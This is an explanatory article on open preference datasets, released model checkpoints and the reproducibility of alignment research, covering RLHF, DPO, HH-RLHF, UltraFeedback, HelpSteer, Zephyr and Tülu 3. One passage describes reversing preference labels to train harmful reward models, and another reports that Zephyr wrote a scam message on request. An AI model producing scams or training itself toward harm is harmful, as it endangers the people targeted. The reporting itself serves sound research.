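# Open Datasets and Released Models in Alignment Research, and the Reproducibility of Work Built on Them

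## What gets released, and how the pieces fit together

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, and how to detect when they do not. Much of the published work on language models reuses parts that others have put online. For example, a small group might download a company's trained model and a university's file of human judgements, change one step of the training, and measure the effect. This saves a great deal of money, but the group also inherits any errors in the model and data, and any gaps in their documentation.

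Researchers call each released dataset, model or piece of code an artifact. Following a model through its training is the easiest way to see what each artifact is for.

### From base model to assistant

Developers first train a neural network to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. This step, called pretraining, produces a base model. The numbers that training adjusts are the model's weights, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model.

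A base model continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives two models the same unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built on that base model, names Bush, gives the dates of his presidency and stops.

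Post-training is everything that turns the first kind of behaviour into the second. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, set out the classic recipe. It starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to predict the next word in well-written answers to questions. People then compare pairs of answers, and developers use these comparisons to train a reward model that scores answers. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant so that its answers score highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

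Developers now add more training stages. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model from a Swiss public project. The model goes through SFT, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A short final stage moves its answers closer to a published charter of principles.

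These stages require very different amounts of compute. Lambert puts the pretraining of DeepSeek V3 at 2.8 million GPU-hours, and the reinforcement learning that turned it into the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 at 147,000. The charter stage for the small Apertus model took two hours on 128 GPUs, or 256 GPU-hours. Few academic groups can afford pretraining at DeepSeek's scale, but many can afford a few hundred GPU-hours, so alignment researchers tend to start from an existing base model and do the post-training themselves.

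They need preference data for that. Each record holds a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The pair below is invented, based on Lambert's contrast between blunt and supportive replies to an anxious user.

| Field | Text |
|---|---|
| Prompt | I have a job interview tomorrow and I can't stop worrying about it. |
| Chosen | That is a hard evening to get through, and plenty of people feel the same way. Pick two things you want the panel to remember about you, say them aloud once, and then leave it alone and rest. |
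| Rejected | There is nothing to worry about. Read through your notes again and go to bed. |

The record doesn't include the reason for the choice. The labeller may have liked the sympathy, the concrete advice, or the greater length, and a model trained on thousands of such pairs can learn any of these preferences. (Lambert lists length bias as a known problem with RLHF.) The record also doesn't identify the labeller. Its three fields look the same whether the judgement came from a person or from a language model, which researchers call AI feedback.

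### Turning judgements into scores

A reward model takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and outputs one number, $r(x,y)$. Developers usually make it from the fine-tuned assistant by adding a small layer at the end. The link between these numbers and people's choices comes from the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives every item a positive strength $p$ and assumes that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, with $y^+$ for the chosen answer and $y^-$ for the rejected one, gives

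$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y^+)}}{e^{r(x,y^+)}+e^{r(x,y^-)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average over the dataset of

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big).$$

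Suppose the reward model gives the sympathetic answer 2.0 and the curt one 0.5. The predicted probability that a judge prefers the sympathetic answer is then $\sigma(2.0 - 0.5) \approx 0.82$, and the loss is about 0.20. If the two scores are swapped, the probability falls to 0.18 and the loss rises to 1.70. The size of the gradient with respect to the score difference is one minus the predicted probability, so it is 0.18 for the correctly ordered pair and 0.82 for the wrongly ordered one. The weight updates therefore come mostly from pairs that the model still gets wrong.

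The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both leaves every probability unchanged, so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself, and scores from different reward models are not comparable. The scores also don't show why labellers disagree. If six labellers in ten prefer one answer, the best-fitting gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$, whether the split comes from careless labelling or a real difference in values.

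With a reward model in hand, developers train the assistant, written $\pi_\theta$, towards

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average score of the assistant's answers. The second is a penalty for diverging from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the assistant after SFT, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it was fitted on. If the assistant diverges far enough from the reference model, it will produce bad answers that score well.

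### Training on the pairs directly

Running this loop means handling several large models at once and generating fresh answers throughout. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way round it. The objective above has an exact solution: the best assistant is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

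$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is the DPO loss:

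$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right).$$

Each training step makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely, relative to the reference model, with the largest changes for pairs the model orders wrongly. At the start, the assistant and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If $\beta = 0.1$ and training has made the chosen answer twenty times as likely as before and the rejected one a twentieth as likely, the bracket is about 0.6 and the loss about 0.44. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two logarithms, it can also fall while both answers become less likely, provided the rejected one drops by a larger factor.

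DPO suits people who work with borrowed data, because it needs no new answers or judgements. Ideally the reference model is the one that wrote the answers in the dataset, but Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that this model may be unavailable for a public dataset. In that case, they first fine-tune a substitute on the chosen answers. A DPO result is therefore specific to its combination of dataset, starting checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and settings such as $\beta$ and the learning rate.

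### Degrees of release

Developers differ widely in how much of this chain they publish. The most closed models are available to outsiders only through an interface that takes prompts and returns answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is a current example, and Lambert's lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) puts the Claude and GPT models in this class. Researchers can test how such a model behaves, but they cannot examine its weights, and they can alter it only in ways the company offers.

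An open-weight model is one that anyone may download, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 (July 2026). A researcher with enough hardware can fine-tune Kimi K3 or record its internal activity, but has no access to the text and code used to train it.

Some developers also release intermediate checkpoints, which let researchers look for the stage of training at which a behaviour first appears. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a 16-billion-parameter model released with checkpoints from pretraining, from two further stages before post-training, and from SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The release also includes the training code and data mixtures, which makes Instella-MoE a fully open model, meaning one whose weights, training data and training code are all public.

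Apertus 1.5 is also fully open, and its release shows how openness can help alignment research. Xu and colleagues published separate checkpoints of the 8-billion-parameter model after pretraining, SFT, reinforcement learning and DPO, along with the preference pairs and the larger pool of rated answers they came from. Another group can take the checkpoint from before DPO, run DPO on its own pairs, and compare the result with the official model. Downloaders must first accept a use policy.

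Four degrees are a simplification. NVIDIA, for example, releases much but not all of the data behind its Nemotron models. In *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024) treat preference datasets, evaluation datasets, checkpoints and several kinds of code as separate components, each of which a developer can release or withhold. They also observe that some people treat openness as a gradient, some as a score, and some as a yes-or-no question. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests models, scored models for openness, and none of those it rated at launch received full marks.

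Openness can also differ between stages of one model's training. The European Open Source AI Index assesses the data behind the base model separately from the data behind the finished assistant. Lambert, for example, lists Tülu 3 among fully open models for its post-training, but its 405B version is built on Llama 3.1. Researchers can trace the data Ai2 used to post-train that version, but not the pretraining data, which Meta has not released.

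The best-known attempt at a yes-or-no standard comes from the Open Source Initiative, the organisation behind the long-standing definition of open-source software. Version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system. The developer must supply the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", a description full enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The definition mentions intermediate checkpoints only as an example of what the parameters might include. The data itself need not always be public. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* cite medical AI as a field where the law may forbid sharing it.

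Prominent models mostly fall short of this. The September edition of Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the data recipe that the definition asks for. Mozilla prints the ten points of the older software definition beside this finding, which is slightly confusing because those points do not cover training data. Other models do better. When volunteers tried out the AI definition during its drafting, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. The Open Source Initiative does not regard those results as certifications.

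A more detailed audit supports the same conclusion. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the pretraining documentation of 41 model releases against 24 criteria. None of the 27 open-weight entries provided training code or enough information to replicate the data, whereas all 14 open-source entries did. Islam and Zaman say this split partly reflects how the models were classified, because the same facts helped determine each model's group. Their comparison of successive releases within model families is more informative. Across 24 pairs, disclosure scores fell in 11 and rose in six. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17, but each met three criteria that the other missed. A family's reputation for openness is therefore a poor guide to what is available for any one version.

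### Reproduction and replication

Reproduction and replication both depend on these releases, though researchers often use the two terms loosely. A reproduction obtains a published result again with the same data, models and method. A replication tests whether the finding holds with new data, another model or an independent implementation. Reproducing a DPO experiment requires the original preference pairs, starting checkpoint, code and settings, while replicating it requires a good description and any suitable open-weight model.

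Before Xu and colleagues add a benchmark to their test suite, which covers toxicity, bias and safety among other things, they run it on openly released models to check that they can reproduce the published scores. If they cannot, they leave the benchmark out of their reported results. Some benchmarks use a language model as judge, and Xu and colleagues sometimes use a different judge from the original. This changes the method, so the run is no longer a reproduction, and they warn that the absolute scores are not directly comparable.

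Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters, on controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. Lambert, who worked on some later DPO models, recalls that for months nobody trained a clearly influential model with the method. Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 succeeded with it late in 2023, after their developers found a lower learning rate that worked. The original result did replicate on other models, but someone who had tried DPO earlier with the wrong learning rate could reasonably have concluded that it did not.

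Xu and colleagues had a problem of this kind with their charter stage. It worked on the 8-billion-parameter model but damaged the 70-billion-parameter model's performance, most visibly in mathematics, and they released the larger model without it. They found only later that the damage came from a mismatch between two training runs in the settings of the tokenizer, the component that splits text into units. After they corrected the settings, training was stable and alignment with the charter rose by 2.4%, a smaller gain than on the 8-billion-parameter model.

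## How open preference datasets are made, and the case for releasing them

Anyone who makes a preference dataset has to choose the prompts, the models that answer them and the judges. OpenAI set an early precedent by releasing human comparisons of short summaries from its 2020 work on summarization. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) count 92,858 pairs in that release in *UltraFeedback*, with answers averaging about 37 tokens (words or fragments of words). Those comparisons cover only one task. Training a general assistant takes judgements about conversations on any subject, and Anthropic released a large set of those in 2022.

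### HH-RLHF: crowdworkers choose between two answers

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic built the dataset now known as HH-RLHF. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model, usually one with 52 billion parameters. At each of the model's turns, they picked one of two possible answers, and the conversation continued from the one they picked. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

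The workers did two tasks. For the helpfulness data, they asked the model for help with anything that can be done in text and picked the more helpful and honest answer. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the *more harmful* answer, so a developer who wants a harmless model has to treat their pick as the rejected answer. Bai and colleagues advise against copying this design. Because each conversation continued from the more harmful answer, the data contains many examples of things going wrong and few of a model handling a harmful request well.

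Anthropic collected the comparisons in three tranches, using better models each time.

| Tranche | Where the answers came from | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A model that had not yet been through RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The best of several candidates (usually 16), as scored by a reward model trained on the base tranche | 52,000 | 2,000 |
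| Online | RLHF models, updated roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | none |

Quality control was light. Anthropic recruited workers through Mechanical Turk and Upwork, and found early on that roughly 20 people produced about 80% of its data. It vetted workers on how well they wrote, because it expected people who hold interesting conversations to judge answers well too, but it did not check whether their choices agreed with anyone else's. Bai and colleagues later found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Workers also did little fact-checking, and often preferred answers containing web links that did not work.

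Anthropic released the helpfulness data with the paper and promised to release the rest later. The harmlessness data followed. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 160,000 comparisons in the full dataset and lists its licence as MIT, which allows commercial use with very few conditions.

### UltraFeedback: GPT-4 as the judge

Cui and colleagues, a group centred on Tsinghua University, wanted more preference data than open-source researchers could afford to buy from people, so they used OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge. They took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets, including ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users volunteered, and TruthfulQA, which other researchers use as a test.

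For each prompt, Cui and colleagues drew four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from the small Alpaca-7B to GPT-4. They included several sizes of the same model family because strong and weak members of a family tend to write in a similar style. If every polished answer came from a strong model, a reward model could learn to score polish instead of quality. To vary the answers further, they gave each model a randomly chosen principle to follow, such as one about honesty.

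GPT-4 then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The prompt included all four answers and a written standard for each score, and required a reason for every score given. In a separate pass, GPT-4 critiqued each answer alone and gave it one overall score. On WebGPT, a set of human comparisons that Cui and colleagues kept out of training, a reward model trained on the four-part scores predicted people's choices 65.2% of the time, against 62.0% for one trained on the overall scores. The gap could come from the finer scoring or the side-by-side view, since the two passes differed in both.

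UltraFeedback contains 255,864 scored answers, from which Cui and colleagues count 340,025 pairs. Anyone who downloads the scores can pair the answers differently. According to Lambert's *Preference Data*, a common method is to match the highest-rated answer with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. Two groups that both report training on UltraFeedback may therefore have used different pairs.

A reward model trained only on UltraFeedback, whose scores come from GPT-4, predicted people's choices 66.8% of the time, averaged over four human-judged datasets. Adding human data to the training raised the average to 71.0%, but that data came from three of the four datasets. On the fourth, WebGPT, accuracy was 65.1% without the human data and 65.2% with it. So on an unfamiliar dataset, training on GPT-4's scores alone worked about as well as training on the mixture, although neither model was especially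 accurate.

Using GPT-4 also brought legal complications. Wang and colleagues point out that the terms of several model providers forbid using a model's output to develop competing models. Universities can usually accept that restriction, but a company that trains its product on UltraFeedback takes a legal risk.

### HelpSteer: human ratings collected for release

NVIDIA's HelpSteer series went back to human judges. Its developers wanted data that companies could use freely, and this affected most of their choices. More than 95% of the prompts in HelpSteer2 come from ShareGPT, but Wang and colleagues kept only the users' side of each conversation, in case ChatGPT's replies carried licensing restrictions. When a prompt needed earlier replies for context, an in-house model wrote new ones. NVIDIA had trained that model partly on HH-RLHF, so HelpSteer2 draws indirectly on Anthropic's dataset.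 NVIDIA's models also wrote about 86% of the answers to be judged. The open-weight model Mixtral 8x7B wrote 7.9%, and people wrote the rest.

About 1,000 annotators in the United States, hired through the data vendor Scale AI, rated every answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each answer, and two more rated it if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after they clarified the guidelines, kept only the three closest ratings and removed unreliable annotators, and to 0.791 after they dropped answers on which raters still disagreed widely. Part of the improvement therefore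 comes from deleting disagreements, some of which Wang and colleagues accept were genuine differences of taste.

About half of all the annotations were discarded. The final dataset has 10,681 prompts with two rated answers each. It was released under CC-BY-4.0, a licence that allows any use with attribution.

HelpSteer2, a small, expensive dataset, performed well against larger ones. Wang and colleagues trained the same base model, Llama 3 70B, on several datasets and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. The model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8%, compared with 79.1% for the volunteer-made Open Assistant dataset and 73.9% for HH-RLHF. The ranking depends somewhat on the test. On an optional category built from older test sets, which the headline score leaves out, HH-RLHF scored slightly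 higher than HelpSteer2 (68.8% to 66.5%).

The annotators had also compared the two answers directly, but NVIDIA did not release those comparisons at first. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) explain in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that they had lacked the resources to show experimentally that the comparisons were useful. They eventually released 7,118 pairs with written reasons for the choices, which preference datasets usually lack.

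The next release, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), was much larger, with 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Annotators for science questions needed a relevant degree, and those for code needed experience as software engineers. The answers came from 17 models whose terms allowed commercial reuse. NVIDIA had to sign a contract with Mistral before publishing answers from two of Mistral's models.

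| Dataset | Size | Judges | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (2022) | over 160,000 comparisons | Crowdworkers, mostly in the US | MIT |
| UltraFeedback (2023) | 63,967 prompts, four answers each | GPT-4 | OpenAI's terms can limit commercial use |
| HelpSteer2 (2024) | 10,681 prompts, two answers each | About 1,000 US annotators | CC-BY-4.0 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | 40,476 comparisons | Over 6,400 annotators, many of them specialists | CC-BY-4.0 |

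### Why few groups collect their own

The main obstacle is money. Lambert's example of a *small* contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with data delivered weekly. During the first few batches, the buyer learns what its instructions left out and the vendor adjusts. Buyers discard more of these early batches than of later ones. They hope the data will visibly improve the model by the fourth or fifth week. A team doing this for the first time may not manage that, and then has to keep paying for judgements of answers from a model it has little confidence in.

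Having the budget to buy preference data isn't always enough. Vendors have a limited supply of good annotators and favour large or famous customers. They schedule their workers weeks ahead, so buyers who fall behind can't easily move the dates. Buyers also need working training and testing code before the first batch arrives, or they can't tell the vendor what to fix. Few university groups have all of this, and many new projects use AI feedback or somebody else's reward model instead.

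Groups that buy preference data may be unable to share it. Lambert warns that a vendor's default contract often prohibits open release in the fine print. A buyer who wants to publish the data has to notice the clause and negotiate its removal before signing.

As a result, much of the human data behind well-known models is private. Meta disclosed that it used over a million comparisons for Llama 2, and 10 million samples for Llama 3's fine-tuning and preference modelling combined, but gave little further detail. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model had been released with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developer collected it. NVIDIA seems to come closest, having published the HelpSteer2 comparisons, the annotators' guidelines, a reward model and an assistant. But it built the reward model on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, whose preference data Meta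 has not released. Outsiders also don't know what mix of human and AI judgements goes into the latest models.

### Alignment data as a public good

Bai and colleagues argued against this secrecy when they released HH-RLHF. Part of their argument was about who should decide how AI behaves. They had let crowdworkers use their own common sense about what was helpful or harmful, which was good enough for testing a training method. But they thought researchers alone should not make that decision for AI systems in public use. Several research groups had by then settled on ranked comparisons as a format, so people outside the laboratories could now supply such data. Bai and colleagues suggested that an independent organisation with legal, ethical and cultural expertise might build a high-quality dataset and give a wider group of people a say in its contents.

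The other argument for release is that outsiders can't verify a company's safety claims or learn from its mistakes if it keeps its alignment data to itself. Both abilities matter more as AI systems become more powerful, and sharing the data is an easy remedy. Bai and colleagues also worried that companies would treat alignment data as a commercial advantage, which could make AI less safe overall. They concluded that developers should keep alignment data separate from commercial data and share it openly.

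They anticipated the worry about misuse too. Language models can do harm, they wrote, but "no such argument can be made for alignment data". This is too strong, and their own next section shows why. There they observe that anyone who can optimise for harmlessness can "flip the sign" and produce a harmful system. In terms of the Bradley-Terry loss, swapping the chosen and rejected answers gives

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^-)-r(x,y^+)\big),$$

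which is the original loss with $-r$ in place of $r$. A reward model that fits the original data well becomes, with its sign reversed, an equally good fit to the swapped data. Bai and colleagues mention that this once happened by accident, when a bug reversed a sign during the fine-tuning of GPT-2 and produced a model that wrote fluent text with negative sentiment.

Swapped labels do real damage in larger models as well. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, deliberately trained some reward models on data with flipped preferences. The worst scored 6.1% on a test where guessing gives 25%. When they trained an assistant against it, the assistant's average score on nine tasks fell from 54.1 to 38.0. (The tasks mostly measure general ability, so this doesn't show how *dangerous* a model someone could make this way.)

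But the data may add little to what a malicious user can already do. Reversing it is only useful to someone who has a capable model's weights and the means to train it. Such a person may not need harmlessness data, because Bai and colleagues found that models trained only to be helpful were easier to use for harm. The possibility of reversal is a better reason to stop calling alignment data harmless than to withhold it, particularly from researchers who need it to study refusals.

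Privacy is a serious objection to releasing some kinds of data. Companies sometimes show ordinary users two answers and record which one they choose, and those conversations can contain private details. But a developer can make data specifically for release. Anthropic paid people to talk to its models. NVIDIA used conversations that users had already shared on ShareGPT, which Wang and colleagues chose for its variety of real use, and told annotators to skip anything containing names, addresses or other personal information. A developer can therefore use real prompts without drawing on its own customers' conversations.

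The commercial objection is harder to answer, because it is unclear whether alignment data can be kept separate from commercial data. Customers pay for helpfulness. Bai and colleagues report that RLHF made their larger models better at most standard tests, and they present this as good news because it means safety training need not reduce performance. It also means that a company that releases its helpfulness data may be giving away part of its product. Harmlessness data is easier to separate from the product, but it is also the easiest to misuse, since someone could reverse the preferences to train a harmful model.

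Laboratories' behavior since then suggests that commercial concerns usually outweigh the case for release. Wang and colleagues compare nine general-purpose preference datasets released between 2022 and early 2025. HH-RLHF, the oldest, is the only one from a company that sells a leading closed model. They also note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data. Three of the nine datasets come from NVIDIA, which earns most of its money from chips and probably loses little when other people train better models.

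None of the datasets described here came from anything like the independent organisation. Anthropic left the standards to its crowdworkers, Cui and colleagues wrote a rubric for GPT-4, and NVIDIA wrote guidelines for its annotators. HelpSteer3 drew annotators from many more countries than its predecessor, but they still applied NVIDIA's guidelines.

### The limits of answers from other models

Releasing more datasets would not solve another problem, which is that every preference pair contains answers from particular models. Lambert advises collecting judgements on answers from the model being trained or a closely related one, which researchers call "on-policy" data. Models differ in phrasing, length and layout, so a reward model trained on some models' answers may misjudge another's. If the new model is also much better, both answers in an old pair may be worse than anything it would write,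 and knowing which one was preferred would then be of little help in improving it.

Bai and colleagues saw signs of this. For one test question, people wrote two answers, one honest but unhelpful and the other fluent but subtly wrong. The reward models strongly favoured the wrong answer, and Bai and colleagues suspect this was because the training data contained only model-written answers. Collecting fresh comparisons from updated models also improved their assistants, as judged by crowdworkers. They caution that the crowdworkers probably got better during the project too, but they also ran a controlled comparison with the amount of data held fixed.

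The experiments in *RewardBench 2* are more systematic. Malik and colleagues built a test of 1,865 prompts, most of which ask a reward model to pick the one good answer out of four. They then used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train the same assistant (Ai2's Tülu 3 8B after SFT) separately with each of 17 reward models. They also had the assistant write 16 answers to each question before PPO training, and kept the answer that each reward model scored highest. The table leaves out the three reward models with flipped labels. "Tülu" data is Ai2's preference mixture for Tülu 3, and "Skywork" data is a collection that another group assembled from existing datasets.

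| Reward model's starting point | Preference data | RewardBench 2 score | Best of 16 answers | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 49.8–60.0 | 48.0–53.6 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B, SFT or final version | Tülu and Skywork | 64.8–68.7 | 51.7–53.8 | 59.8–60.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork only | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
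| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu and Skywork | 71.9–72.9 | 55.7–56.4 | 54.5–55.8 |

The assistant scored 54.1 before PPO. The reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among finished answers, yet they improved the assistant least when used for training, and one barely improved it. This is surprising because the Meta and Ai2 models used as starting points share the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ only in their post-training.

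Lambert, a co-author of the paper, cites it as evidence that on-policy preference data matters, but it supports that only indirectly. The comparison between the first and fourth rows keeps the preference data the same and changes the model that the reward model was initialized from. The comparison between the first and third rows changes the data, and the result is worse. But the Skywork collection differs from Tülu's in prompts, judges and size as well as in the source of the answers, and Malik and colleagues attribute the drop to the prompts. A direct test would keep the prompts and judges fixed and change only the source of the answers.

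They advise copying the recipe behind a good reward model instead of downloading the finished model. For public preference data, this means training a new reward model on the pairs, starting from the assistant that it will later score. A group can reuse all the prompts, but the judgements apply only to the old answers. With AI feedback, the group can replace the judgements fairly cheaply by generating new answers and asking a model to judge them. Ai2 did this for the Tülu mixture, which contains about 270,000 pairs judged by GPT-4o and includes answers from Tülu's own SFT model. Replacing human judgements means hiring annotators again. HelpSteer3's 6,400 annotators judged only answers from models that were popular in August 2024.

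## What released models let small groups do

A preference dataset is useful only to someone who has a model to train on it. A group can learn more from that model if the developer released the checkpoints and training data as well as the weights. The training data help most, because the group can change them, repeat part of the training and measure the effect.

### Zephyr-7B: an assistant assembled from released parts

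In 2023 a team at Hugging Face, which runs a popular site for sharing models and datasets, built an assistant almost entirely from other people's work. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) lists what they used.

| Part | What it is | Use in Zephyr-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | A base model from the French company Mistral | Starting weights |
| UltraChat | 1.47 million dialogues written by GPT-3.5 Turbo | SFT |
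| UltraFeedback | Answers from many models, scored by GPT-4 | Preference pairs |
| DPO | A training method | Training on the pairs |

After SFT on all of UltraChat, the model made capitalisation mistakes and began answers with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. Tunstall and colleagues corrected the capitalisation, filtered out the unhelpful replies and kept about 200,000 dialogues. From UltraFeedback they made one pair per prompt by the common method, using a random lower-rated answer as the rejected one. Always rejecting the worst answer would have made the pairs less varied and easier to learn.

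Each training run took two to four hours on 16 A100 GPUs, or at most 64 GPU-hours. This was little enough compute that the team could leave out one stage at a time and measure the effect. It scored the results on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades a model's answers out of ten.

| Training applied to Mistral 7B | MT-Bench |
|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 |
| SFT on UltraChat | 6.64 |
| SFT on UltraChat, then SFT on UltraFeedback's best answers | 6.19 |
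| SFT on UltraChat, then DPO on UltraFeedback | 7.00 |

DPO failed without SFT because the model had not learned the format of a conversation. Training the model to imitate UltraFeedback's best answers made it slightly worse, but training it on comparisons between answers made it better.

The final version of Zephyr, trained with three passes of DPO over the data, scored 7.34 on MT-Bench. Llama 2 Chat 70B, a model ten times larger that Meta had trained on a lot of human feedback, scored 6.86, and GPT-4 scored 8.99. On a second test, AlpacaEval, Llama 2 Chat 70B was slightly ahead of Zephyr (92.7% to 90.6%). Zephyr was much weaker than the leading closed models at mathematics and coding.

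These scores probably overstate how good Zephyr is. GPT-4 rated the training answers and also graded both tests, and Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that it tends to favour models trained on its output. They aimed to make Zephyr helpful and did not consider safety. When they asked the finished model for a scam text message, it wrote one and added a disclaimer.

### Tülu 3 and Olmo 3: publishing the whole recipe

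Zephyr's recipe was simple, and assistants built this way soon fell behind on mathematics, coding and following precise instructions. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger recipe. Ai2 used about 939,000 prompts for SFT and made about 354,000 preference pairs, partly by writing new answers to 41,635 prompts from UltraFeedback. The last stage applied reinforcement learning to tasks with checkable answers. Ai2 released the data, the training and testing code, a description of methods that didn't work, and a checkpoint after every stage.

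Those checkpoints let outsiders see what each stage contributed. The table gives the models' average scores on Ai2's full set of tests and on the six safety tests within it.

| Model | Measure | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | All tests | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Tülu 3 70B | All tests | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| Tülu 3 70B | Safety | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |

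The overall average rose as safety fell, and the safety score was highest before preference training began. Someone with only the final 8B model would see that it beat Meta's assistant of the same size on safety, 85.5 to 75.2, and might wrongly credit the preference training. Another group can now train the SFT checkpoint on different preference pairs and see whether the drop in safety is avoidable.

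Researchers still use these checkpoints. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) uses those from successive training stages of Zephyr, Tülu 2, Tülu 3, Olmo 2 and Olmo 3, downloaded in September and October 2026. None of these models is close to the frontier, but few stronger ones come with a checkpoint from every stage.

Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, so its public record covers only the training after pretraining. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) covers pretraining too. Ai2 trained the Olmo 3 models from scratch, at 7 and 32 billion parameters, and published all the training data, including a pretraining mix of 5.9 trillion tokens. It also published samples of 150 billion and 10 billion tokens for groups with less compute.

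The flagship 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days to train on 1,024 H100 GPUs, or about 1.4 million GPU-hours. That is more than 20,000 times the GPU-hours of a Zephyr run, and on faster GPUs. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per GPU-hour and leaving out most of the research that produced the recipe. A small group will not repeat that run, but it can start from any saved stage and do only the training that follows.

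Complete openness did not reduce performance much at this size. An updated version, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, scored 78.1 on a 2025 mathematics competition, against 70.9 for Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3 32B. It scored lower on graduate-level science questions, 57.5 against 67.3. Ai2 trained its model on about a sixth as many tokens as Alibaba used. Because Ai2's training data is public, researchers can also trace the model's reasoning back to text it was trained on, which is impossible with Qwen 3.

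### Pythia: altering the data and training again

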